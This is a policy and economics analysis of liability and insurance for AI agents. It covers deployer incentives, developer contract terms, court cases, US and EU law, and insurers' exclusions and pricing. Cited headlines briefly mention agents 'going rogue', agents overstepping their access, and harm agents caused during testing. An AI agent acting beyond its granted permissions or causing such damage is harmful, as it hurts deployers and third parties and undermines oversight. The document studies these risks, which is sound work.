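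Tsoy assumes that deployers pay for accidents, while Catalini and colleagues ask what happens when they don't. The two models are compatible, since a firm in Tsoy's model would also invest nothing in reliability if accidents cost it nothing. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, and its main welfare measure omits the harm accidents do to consumers. It is therefore better evidence about frequent, modest errors than about rare, catastrophic ones.

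Even when a firm bears every loss, the manager who decides whether to pay for review may not. Suppose the refund agent's tail failures are ten times rarer and ten times more expensive, so that one ticket in 100,000 costs 1 million dollars. A manager's department handles 50,000 tickets over two years. Skipping review saves 75,000 dollars, and there is a 61 per cent chance that no such failure occurs in that time. If the manager's bonus depends on those two years, skipping review will usually look like a good decision.

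Catalini and colleagues describe a similar danger in work such as corporate strategy, where quarterly figures can look good for years before anyone discovers a mistake. They don't test whether managers' pay leads them to check agents less. The effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### What pushes deployers towards reliability

A deployer has the most dependable incentive to prevent failures when they damage its own business. If a company's agent deletes the company's sales records, the company pays for the recovery regardless of the law. The incentive is weaker if the money comes from the budget of a department other than the one using the agent, and it doesn't protect outsiders whose data the agent leaks.

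The risk of losing customers also gives a deployer a strong incentive to prevent failures, provided that customers notice the failure and know whom to blame. With a 10 per cent liability share, the refund agent's deployer pays 10,000 dollars per tail failure. If each failure also cost it about 6,700 dollars in future profit from departing customers, review would become worthwhile. A damaged reputation can also drive away potential customers, but only if they hear about the failure. Reputation does little to prevent small, wrong refunds that nobody traces to an agent.

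A large buyer can insist on test results, activity logs and compensation before it signs a contract. A small buyer usually has to accept the seller's standard terms, and a promise of compensation is worth little if the seller can't pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also notes that contracts divide losses between the deployer and its supplier but leave out the person harmed.

Regulation can help where the other forces are weak, because a regulator can require precautions before anyone is hurt, regardless of the firm's assets. It works best when the regulator knows which precautions to require and can check that firms take them. Shavell points out that regulation doesn't make firms pay for the harm that still occurs, so they may still do too much of a risky activity. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, but a very strict one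 could lead firms to give up the AI model or its developer to leave the market.

### Keeping out a safer agent

Deployers can also be too cautious. Suppose that clerks corrupt the payment records once in 50,000 tickets and the agent does so once in 100,000. Each incident does 100,000 dollars of damage, so replacing the clerks is worth 4.30 + 2.00 − 1.00 = 5.30 dollars a ticket to society. But suppose also that only the agent's mistakes make the news, and that each one costs the deployer 1 million dollars in total, mostly because customers move to competitors. The deployer would then lose 3.70 dollars a ticket by using the agent unattended, and 20 cents a ticket even with a reviewer who catches half the failures. It therefore keeps the clerks, even though they corrupt the records twice as often.

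The deployer's liability share here is effectively 1,000 per cent, but a low share can also discourage the deployer from adopting a safer agent. Suppose an agent costs a dollar more per ticket than a clerk and prevents 2 dollars of damage. A deployer that bears a tenth of the damage avoids only 20 cents of it for the extra dollar, so it has no financial reason to switch.

The experiment by Erlei and colleagues provides some evidence of excessive caution. Even when participants had full information and could identify systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, they delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions and earned about 20 per cent less than if they had always delegated. They may have feared the AI's mistakes, but they may also have overrated their own judgement or wanted to stay in control. A company's managers might behave differently with more at stake.

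### Predictions that evidence can test

If liability shares matter as much as these models imply, deployers will pay for reliability where losses are visible, traceable and their own, and neglect it where losses come late or fall on outsiders. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Perils of Agency*, for which they interviewed 35 people who build agents at IBM. These developers acted on risks to an agent's performance, its adoption, live systems or clients' needs, and considered job losses and users' privacy later. They hesitated over fixes that would delay or weaken the product. The interviews are evidence about priorities, but they cover a single company and don't measure spending.

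Refund errors would provide a better test of the theory. The deployer loses money if its agent refunds a customer 50 dollars too much, while the customer bears the loss if the refund is 50 dollars too small. The theory predicts that deployers will check more carefully for overpayments, even when both errors are equally common and equally easy to find. If they check equally carefully for both, either the share of the loss they bear matters less than the theory implies, or customers' complaints give them enough reason to look for underpayments too.

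Changes over time could test other parts of the argument. When a new contract or law makes a deployer pay for more of its failures, its spending on review should rise even if its agents haven't changed. When a rival launches an unreviewed agent, deployers that bear little of the liability for failures should be the first to drop their own reviews. And if managers' short-term rewards matter, companies will neglect failures that take years to appear, even those they will eventually pay for themselves.

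Comparisons between companies need more care because visible errors are often easy to check. A deployer might review invoices and neglect long-term advice because an invoice takes only a minute to verify. A fair test would compare tasks that take similar effort to verify and whose errors cause similar total losses, but that differ mainly in who bears those losses.

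## Who is legally responsible for an agent's losses

How much of a loss a deployer bears depends partly on who can sue whom, what they must prove and what contracts they have signed. Suppose a shop buys the hypothetical refund agent from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model. The agent corrupts the shop's payment records and causes 100,000 dollars in losses. The shop loses 60,000 dollars to repairs and missed sales. The other 40,000 dollars falls on 400 customers whom the shop charged twice because of the fault. The shop refunds the extra charges, but each customer has already paid 100 dollars in bank fees.

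The customers will probably seek compensation from the shop, since they may never have heard of the vendor. They must show that the shop broke its contract or failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused the fees. The shop's terms of sale may limit what it owes, although consumer law often restricts such terms. Few people sue over 100 dollars. If a quarter of the customers claim and win, the shop pays them 10,000 dollars and bears 70 per cent of the total loss.

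The shop can then try to recover money from the vendor. It must show that the vendor broke the contract or was careless, and that the fault lay in the agent rather than in the shop's setup. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the likely dispute, in which the business blames the developer and the developer replies that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. If the contract caps damages at a year's fees of 20,000 dollars, the shop can recover no more than that and still bears at least half of the loss.

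The vendor faces the same obstacles if it tries to recover its losses from the model's developer, and must also show that the model, rather than the vendor's own software, caused the failure. The customers could sue the vendor or developer directly, and they wouldn't be bound by a contract they never signed. But in many legal systems it is hard to win a negligence claim for purely financial loss against a company the customer has never dealt with.

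The developer probably pays nothing, therefore, but the shop still has good reason to pay for review, mainly because the agent damaged the shop's own records. If the whole loss had fallen on customers and only one in ten had claimed, the shop would have paid for 10 per cent of it, and skipping review would have been more profitable.

### What developers' contracts cover

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" and exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and doesn't promise that they are error-free. The customer has to decide "where human review is appropriate".

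Suppose a deployer buys directly from a developer on these terms and pays 5 cents a ticket for 200,000 tickets a year. It could recover at most 10,000 dollars, a tenth of the cost of one tail failure. A vendor that spends 5 million dollars a year would have a much higher cap, but the exclusion of lost data and profits could still rule out most of its claim.

The terms also contain an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer against other people's claims and pay any judgment. It covers claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or the output, infringes intellectual property. If a software company sues a deployer for using code that an agent copied, Anthropic may have to pay, and the cap doesn't apply. The indemnity wouldn't cover a claim that the agent deleted the company's database. The customer also indemnifies Anthropic against claims over data the customer supplies and over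 uses that break Anthropic's policies.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users "responsible for actions [agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users are also responsible for any purchases and must provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. The indemnity for business customers' output again covers only intellectual property, and a customer can lose it by switching off a relevant safety feature.

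A plausible reason developers cover copyright claims but not deletions is that they chose the training data and can roughly estimate the legal risk. The cost of a deletion depends on the customer's permissions and backups, which the developer can't see. Xu and colleagues say that providers commonly disclaim liability for indirect losses and that users are left with uncompensated losses. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and standard terms apply only as far as the law allows.

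### How liability rules change spending on care

Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide how much care was enough. The US judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the expected loss:

$$B < PL$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ its size. If a precaution only reduces the risk, $B$ is compared with the loss it would prevent. A deployer that skips review of the refund agent is negligent if the agent has more than one tail failure in 60,000 tickets, which is also the rate at which review becomes worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted.

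Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The table compares the two rules, assuming all the damage falls on outsiders, who always sue and win. The amounts are the deployer's net gain in dollars per ticket, except in the second column, which shows the combined net gain for everyone.

| Tail-failure rate | Best for everyone | Deployer's choice under negligence | Deployer's choice under strict liability |
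|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Unattended, +3.30 | Unattended, +4.30 | Unattended, +3.30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Reviewed, +1.80 | Reviewed, +2.80 | Reviewed, +1.80 |
| 1 in 2,000 | No deployment, 0 | Reviewed, +2.80 | No deployment, 0 |

The deployer's choice differs only in the last row, where a careful deployer profits under negligence from an agent that costs outsiders 5 dollars a ticket. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the concern that negligence may be an inadequate framework for agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

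The calculation also assumes the court knows the failure rate, but a court sees only one disaster, and the deployer may never have run enough tickets to measure it. Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. If so, negligence could work much like strict liability in practice.

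Courts could also be too lenient. A deployer can show that a person approved every ticket, even if that person rarely stopped anything. With the 13.6 per cent catch rate in Anthropic's experiment and one failure in 10,000 tickets, human review would prevent 1.36 dollars of damage for every 1.50 dollars spent, so the Hand formula wouldn't require it. A deployer might still pay for the review to appear careful in court. Under strict liability, it would gain nothing from a review that didn't prevent enough losses to cover its cost.

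Product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay, usually without proof that it was careless, but the claimant still has to prove the defect. In many US states, courts decide whether a design is defective by comparing its risks with the cost of a safer alternative, a test similar to the Hand formula for negligence. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Where product liability applies, it shifts losses to the developer or vendor, so a deployer may spend less on care unless victims can also sue the deployer.

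### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later cases

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, passengers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied in time. The airline refused because it didn't allow claims after travel, a rule stated on a page the chatbot had linked to.

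Moffatt asked for 880 Canadian dollars. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that relying on that information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

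Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. A sum this small gives an airline little reason to improve a chatbot unless many passengers file claims. If the same answer had misled 100 passengers and only Moffatt had sued, Air Canada would have paid about 1 per cent of their losses.

Rivers found that the airline had been careless without comparing the cost of a better chatbot with the harm it would prevent. He couldn't make that comparison because Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline also relied on contract terms it never produced, so a better-prepared company might win a similar case. The ruling is also not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out.

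In June 2026, a German court likewise held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) also describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers. Rosanes reports that Wolf River Electric, a US solar installer, is suing Google for at least 110 million dollars over allegedly false statements in its AI summaries.

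These cases are about what an AI system told people. There still seems to be no published ruling on who pays when an agent deletes data or sends money. A court that holds a company responsible for its chatbot's answers would probably also hold it responsible to its customers for payments an agent makes from its account. None of these cases settles the harder issue of whether the company could then recover the money from the developer.

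### What US law requires and what Congress may add

People harmed by an agent in the US rely mostly on state law. In California, for example, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill. The bill became law, and since 1 January 2026 it has ruled out a defence much like Air Canada's. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

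The law firm Baker Botts calls this ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. If the shop in the example were in California, it could blame the vendor and the developer, but not the agent. The vendor and the developer could in turn blame the permissions the shop had granted. AB 316 therefore doesn't decide how much each company pays.

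CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed the subpoenas and was investigating possible consumer-protection violations. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat agents as independent actors. The investigation could lead to action over unfair or deceptive practices, but it doesn't determine who must compensate a deployer whose database an agent deletes.

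Congress has not passed a liability law for agents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a separate bipartisan push to make both developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

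### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further for consumers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects even when they aren't at fault, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The previous rules still cover older products, but a substantially modified product can count as new, for example after an update that creates a new hazard the maker hadn't foreseen.

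A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer even if another company built it, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises. The developer of a defective model inside the agent can be liable too, unless the developer proves that the fault lies in the agent's design or in instructions from the agent's manufacturer. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either company.

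Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, how the product works with other products and its ability to keep learning. The European Parliament and Council explain that a company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company can't avoid liability just by giving notice that its agent may make mistakes. Nor can the manufacturer use contract terms to limit what it owes the injured person.

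Victims usually can't examine an agent's code or logs, so if a claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

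If a defect, or its link to the damage, is still too difficult to prove because the technology is complex, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence for some products. It usually can't escape liability by arguing that a later update under its control introduced the defect.

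These rules don't cover the losses agents most often cause, which limits their effect. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. The rules exclude property used only for work, purely financial losses and breaches of privacy. The shop would therefore get nothing for its payment records, and its customers would get nothing for their bank fees. A family whose agent deleted the only copy of its photographs could claim, but if it had a free backup, it might have no financial loss to claim for.

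The person who used the agent can end up bearing the financial loss. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would have to cover any resulting losses themselves.

Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December, and Austria, at least, seems likely to be late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. People generally can't sue a company directly under a directive that their country hasn't implemented, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

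The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members argued that Europe needs less regulation. One Green member wants a law that also covers testing and development. This would fill a gap, because the product directive doesn't apply to a model that its developer has never put on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also connects the renewed debate to harm that agents caused during testing.

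| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| US state negligence law | In force | Companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Defendants can't blame the AI's autonomy |
| FTC investigation | Under way | No ruling on liability |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would make developers liable to third parties |
| EU product liability directive | Adopted, for products marketed after 9 December | Manufacturers pay people for certain losses |
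| EU AI liability directive | Withdrawn | None |

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

Whether the law holds the deployer or the developer liable matters because deployers often can't judge how reliable an agent is, and small ones have to accept standard terms. If both sides understood the risks and could bargain easily, the choice would matter little, because the developer would charge more if it had to pay for failures.

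The case for making deployers pay is that they control what an agent can damage. The shop can greatly reduce the cost of the worst failure by restricting the refund agent's access, without changing the model. Xu and colleagues point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. A developer that paid for every failure would have to charge for risks it couldn't see. Careful customers would then subsidise careless ones, who would have less reason to keep backups.

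Developers, however, are the only ones who can change the model, and one improvement helps all their customers. Suppose 5 million dollars of extra training would cut the refund agent's rare failures from one in 10,000 tickets to one in 20,000, and each failure costs 10,000 dollars. The improvement would save an average of 50 cents a ticket. A deployer with 200,000 tickets a year would save 100,000 dollars a year, far too little to pay for the training, but 1,000 such deployers would save 100 million. If buyers can't tell whether the improvement is real, the developer may not be able to charge for it, but liability for the losses would still give it a reason to do the training.

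Some developers may accept part of this argument. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. But full developer liability could make agents too expensive for harmless uses. A developer that charges 5 cents a ticket would have to raise its price about twentyfold to cover an expected loss of 1 dollar a ticket. Unless it can charge risky customers more, customers whose agents could do very little damage would also have to pay the higher price.

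Splitting every loss in half weakens both companies' incentive to prevent losses. If a safeguard costs 60 cents and prevents 1 dollar of damage, the company that buys it saves only 50 cents, so neither would buy it.

A better rule would make the deployer pay when it skipped a precaution worth its cost, such as a restricted access token or a tested backup, and make the developer pay otherwise. The deployer would then take the precaution to avoid liability. The developer would bear all the remaining losses, so it would gain the full benefit of reducing them. This rule depends on clear standards for deployers and on logs that show what went wrong. Current contracts leave most of the remaining losses with the deployer, even if it was careful.

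An injured outsider shouldn't have to work out whether an agent's developer or its deployer was at fault. The best arrangement is probably to let outsiders claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost, which also protects victims when a small deployer can't pay. The EU directive does this for the losses it covers when both companies count as manufacturers, but it doesn't protect a bank customer who loses money to an agent's mistake.

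## How insurers price, limit and refuse agent risk

Insurance lets a deployer exchange an uncertain loss for a known premium. A firm with 2 million dollars in reserve can't afford a 9-million-dollar failure by its refund agent, but it could run the agent if an insurer agreed to cover most of the loss. Insurers can encourage deployers to be careful by charging less for agents with good safeguards, but paying for deployers' mistakes can also make them less careful.

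### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers find a risk easiest to price when the contract defines the loss clearly, many similar customers face it, their losses are mostly independent, and having cover doesn't make them careless. These conditions are part of a nine-point checklist by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, which also includes affordable premiums and legal cover. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, applied the checklist to generative AI, the technology behind current agents. Generative AI failed three criteria and raised doubts on five more, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a US policy institute. The Geneva Association calls such ratings inherently subjective.

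A narrow agent can meet the first condition. If the refund agent overwrites payment records, its log will record when and how. A complaint that an agent gave poor advice is much harder to settle. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest ordinary cover for database changes that can be verified from logs, and lower limits for disputes about an agent's output, with the customer paying part of each loss.

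Comparable cases are scarcer. CSIS points out that AI's false or infringing output has cost from C$812, in the Air Canada case, to US$1.5 billion, in Anthropic's copyright settlement, though no insurer would put a chatbot's fare advice and a copyright class action in the same group. An insurer that covered only refund agents would face a narrower range of losses and could estimate their frequency better than any single deployer. If it insured 100 shops with 200,000 tickets a year each, and one ticket in 100,000 led to a tail failure, it would see about 200 failures a year, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 14 per cent. Each shop would see about two. The insurer's estimate is useful only if the shops give their agents similar permissions and the model stays the same, and estimating the average cost of a failure takes far more data than estimating its frequency.

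Moral hazard is the risk that insured customers take less care. The refund agent fails once in 10,000 tickets, and a reviewer who costs 1.50 dollars a ticket prevents an average of 9 dollars of damage a ticket. If an insurer pays every loss in return for a fixed premium, the deployer saves 1.50 dollars a ticket by dismissing the reviewer. If the deployer must pay 20 per cent of each loss, review saves it 1.80 dollars a ticket, which is more than the reviewer costs. A deductible of 20,000 dollars, which the deployer pays before the insurer pays anything, has the same effect when a failure costs 100,000 dollars. The insurer could also make review a condition of cover, but it would have to check that the reviewers were really reviewing tickets.

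Insurers also worry about adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. In the Geneva Association's survey of business insurance customers, demand was higher among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures. Those firms may simply have learned from experience, but an insurer that can't tell them from riskier firms has to charge everyone more.

The remaining condition, independence, is the hardest for agents to meet, because thousands of customers may run the same model.

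### When existing policies pay

Most companies have no policy written for agents, so they depend on policies written for other risks. Insurers call a risk "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes it. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* classed more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents as silent, according to Rosanes. The report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells specialist cover and so benefits if buyers distrust their existing policies.

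The shop's refund agent corrupted its records, which cost the shop 60,000 dollars in repairs and missed sales and its customers 40,000 dollars in bank fees. General liability insurance would probably cover neither loss, because it pays mainly for injury to other people, damage to their physical property, and harms such as defamation. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in services that a business provides to clients. The vendor that built the agent may have it, but a shop may not.

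Cyber insurance looks more promising because it covers system recovery and business interruption. However, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, August 2026) explains that most cyber policies assume a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data. The refund agent used access that the shop had deliberately given it, with no attacker or stolen password involved, so the insurer could argue that no security event took place.

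The wording of a policy can decide whether it covers losses caused by an agent. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user", CSIS reports. If the word means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover an agent's actions. But policyholders also have arguments for coverage. *AEye on Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, suggests that cyber or property policies may cover lost business when an AI system fails. A London underwriting body also thinks that common cyber clauses could provide AI cover nobody intended, according to Insurance Times (2026).

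According to the Reuters story, Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the wording for agents. QBE's head of cyber said that if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, the policy still covers the loss. Beazley said it was developing new cover, and MSIG's head of North American cyber expected insurers to keep reviewing their language. Most insurers were clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions. But some were discussing excluding losses that a single model causes at many companies, and some might class an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed. The refund agent's failure could easily be classed this way.

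Many buyers may not know whether their policies cover AI. More than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their insurance already covered generative AI. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, faced similar confusion over cyber risks, and from 2019 it directed its syndicates to state whether each policy covered or excluded them. CSIS proposes the same rule for AI. The rule would probably produce more exclusions at first, but deployers would learn about gaps in their cover before a failure.

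### The new exclusions

Many US insurers base their policies on standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of them.

| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
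|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can produce content or answers, including code. This includes any agent built on a language model. But these forms remove only cover that general liability policies would otherwise provide, so they hardly affect the refund agent, whose failures cause financial losses, and have a much larger effect on an agent that schedules forklifts.

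Berkley, another insurer, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes, directors' decisions and the management of benefit plans. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. CSIS notes that the insurer can therefore invoke it if a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved. A vendor whose policy has this exclusion could lose its cover for the refund agent's mistakes.

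*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, although not all have put them into effect. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those that sought approval, and state regulators have granted more than 80 per cent of such requests, according to reporting by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. AIG also filed but had no current plans to use its exclusion, CSIS reports. In July, the Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The filings are therefore good evidence that insurers want the option to refuse AI risks, but weaker evidence of how many policies now exclude them.

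That executive told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse a customer altogether. This defence is reasonable, because an insurer that can't price the risk of a company's AI may still be willing to cover its delivery vans. Competition will discourage some insurers from using broad AI exclusions, since they make a policy less attractive to a company that uses AI everywhere.

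Lawyers expect disputes over the words "arising out of". *The New AI Coverage Fight*, from the US law firm Shumaker, warns that an exclusion may apply even when AI is not the only cause of a loss. Suppose a scheduling agent sends a worker to a warehouse aisle where a poorly secured shelf falls on her. The insurer could refuse the claim under CG 40 47 because the agent sent her there, while the warehouse operator would reply that the shelf could have fallen on anyone. No leading court case had settled how to read these exclusions when Insurance Journal wrote about them in July.

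Buyers may also struggle to tell which of their systems an exclusion covers (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*). Presenters quoted in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026*, from the US insurance agents' association Big "I", noted that the definitions don't separate a company's own AI tools from services it buys. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions specifically for agents, so more forms may follow.

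### Cover written for AI

A few companies sell the cover that others are removing. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018. The buyer and Munich Re agree on an error rate for an AI system, experts examine the system, and the policy pays if the system performs worse than agreed, whether or not anyone sues.

This design suits frequent mistakes better than rare, costly failures. If the refund agent normally gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong and a bad update raises that to 5 per cent, a policy with a 3 per cent threshold would pay. If the agent corrupts the payment records once in 23,000 tickets, its error rate barely changes, and a policy based only on that rate would pay nothing for a 100,000-dollar loss.

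Armilla sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's syndicates that are run by Chaucer and Axis Capital and bear the losses. The policies cover legal costs and damages when an AI system underperforms or invents facts, up to $25 million per customer. In January 2026, Testudo launched a policy, also through Lloyd's, for medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. It pays for litigation, so a shop that damaged only its own records would receive nothing.

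AIUC offers up to 50 million dollars of cover per customer. To get it, a customer must pass an audit against AIUC-1, the company's standard for agent safety and reliability, and outside evaluators test the agent every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Quarterly testing is more demanding than a questionnaire, and it catches changes that a yearly renewal would miss. It still can't show that tail failures are rare enough, because that would take 180,000 tickets without a failure every quarter for the refund agent. An auditor can more usefully check things that don't need such a large sample, such as whether the agent's access is limited and whether its backups work. AIUC both wrote the standard and sells the insurance that depends on it, so whoever bears the losses should look closely at how many applicants fail.

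Some of the new cover excludes most deployers. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but mainly for companies that develop and deploy their own models. According to the Geneva Association, the cover may not apply to a company that uses a service such as ChatGPT. Underwriters prefer customers who can let them inspect the model, which a company deploying a rented agent can't do. CFC, a specialist insurer, added AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

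The limits on cover are large compared with the refund agent's losses but small compared with those a developer can face. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. CSIS adds that both companies have explored setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive can help a company set money aside for losses, but it doesn't transfer the risk unless it buys reinsurance.

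It is still unknown whether the specialist policies pay promptly. CSIS reports that the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey observed in May 2026 that existing policies were already paying some AI claims. But there seems to be no public account of a specialist policy paying for an agent's mistake, so buyers can rely only on the sellers' promises and the contract wording.

### Pricing one task at a time

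The same refund agent is far more dangerous at a bank than at a bookshop, so a single premium for all its users would not reflect their risk. Xu and colleagues propose insuring monitored tasks instead. Each insured unit, which they call an episode, combines a customer, a type of task, the record of what the agent did and the assets it could have damaged.

The method has three steps. It sorts the agent's actions into classes such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each action for irreversibility, the breadth of possible damage, uncertainty, its position in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. Finally, it combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the contract to estimate the expected claim:

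$$L = p\,v\,(1-\rho)\,E\big[\min(\max(S-k,\,0),\,m)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a loss and $v$ is a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent. $S$ is the size of the loss, $k$ the deductible, $m$ the policy limit, and $\rho$ the share of the remaining loss that the customer pays. The premium is

$$P = (1+\theta)\,E[L] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_{95}(L)$$

where $\theta$ is a percentage added to the expected claims, usually for expenses and profit, and $\lambda$ is the price of holding capital for the worst 5 per cent of cases.

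The paper applies the formula to single episodes, but it is easier to follow over a year. Suppose a shop handles 200,000 tickets, and one in 100,000 causes a 100,000-dollar failure that the log clearly attributes to the agent. With a 10,000-dollar deductible and a 20 per cent share for the shop, the insurer pays 72,000 dollars per failure and expects two failures a year, or 144,000 dollars in claims. In the worst 5 per cent of years, claims average about 392,000 dollars. If $\theta$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the premium is about 212,000 dollars, or 1.06 dollars a ticket. After the premium and its share of the failures, the shop earns an average of 2.96 dollars a ticket, compared with 3.30 uninsured, so it gives up 34 cents a ticket to avoid most of the cost of a very bad year.

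In a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes, the average pricing error fell from $17,700 with one flat premium to $569 with this method. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. When the low-risk customers left, the premium had to rise for those who stayed.

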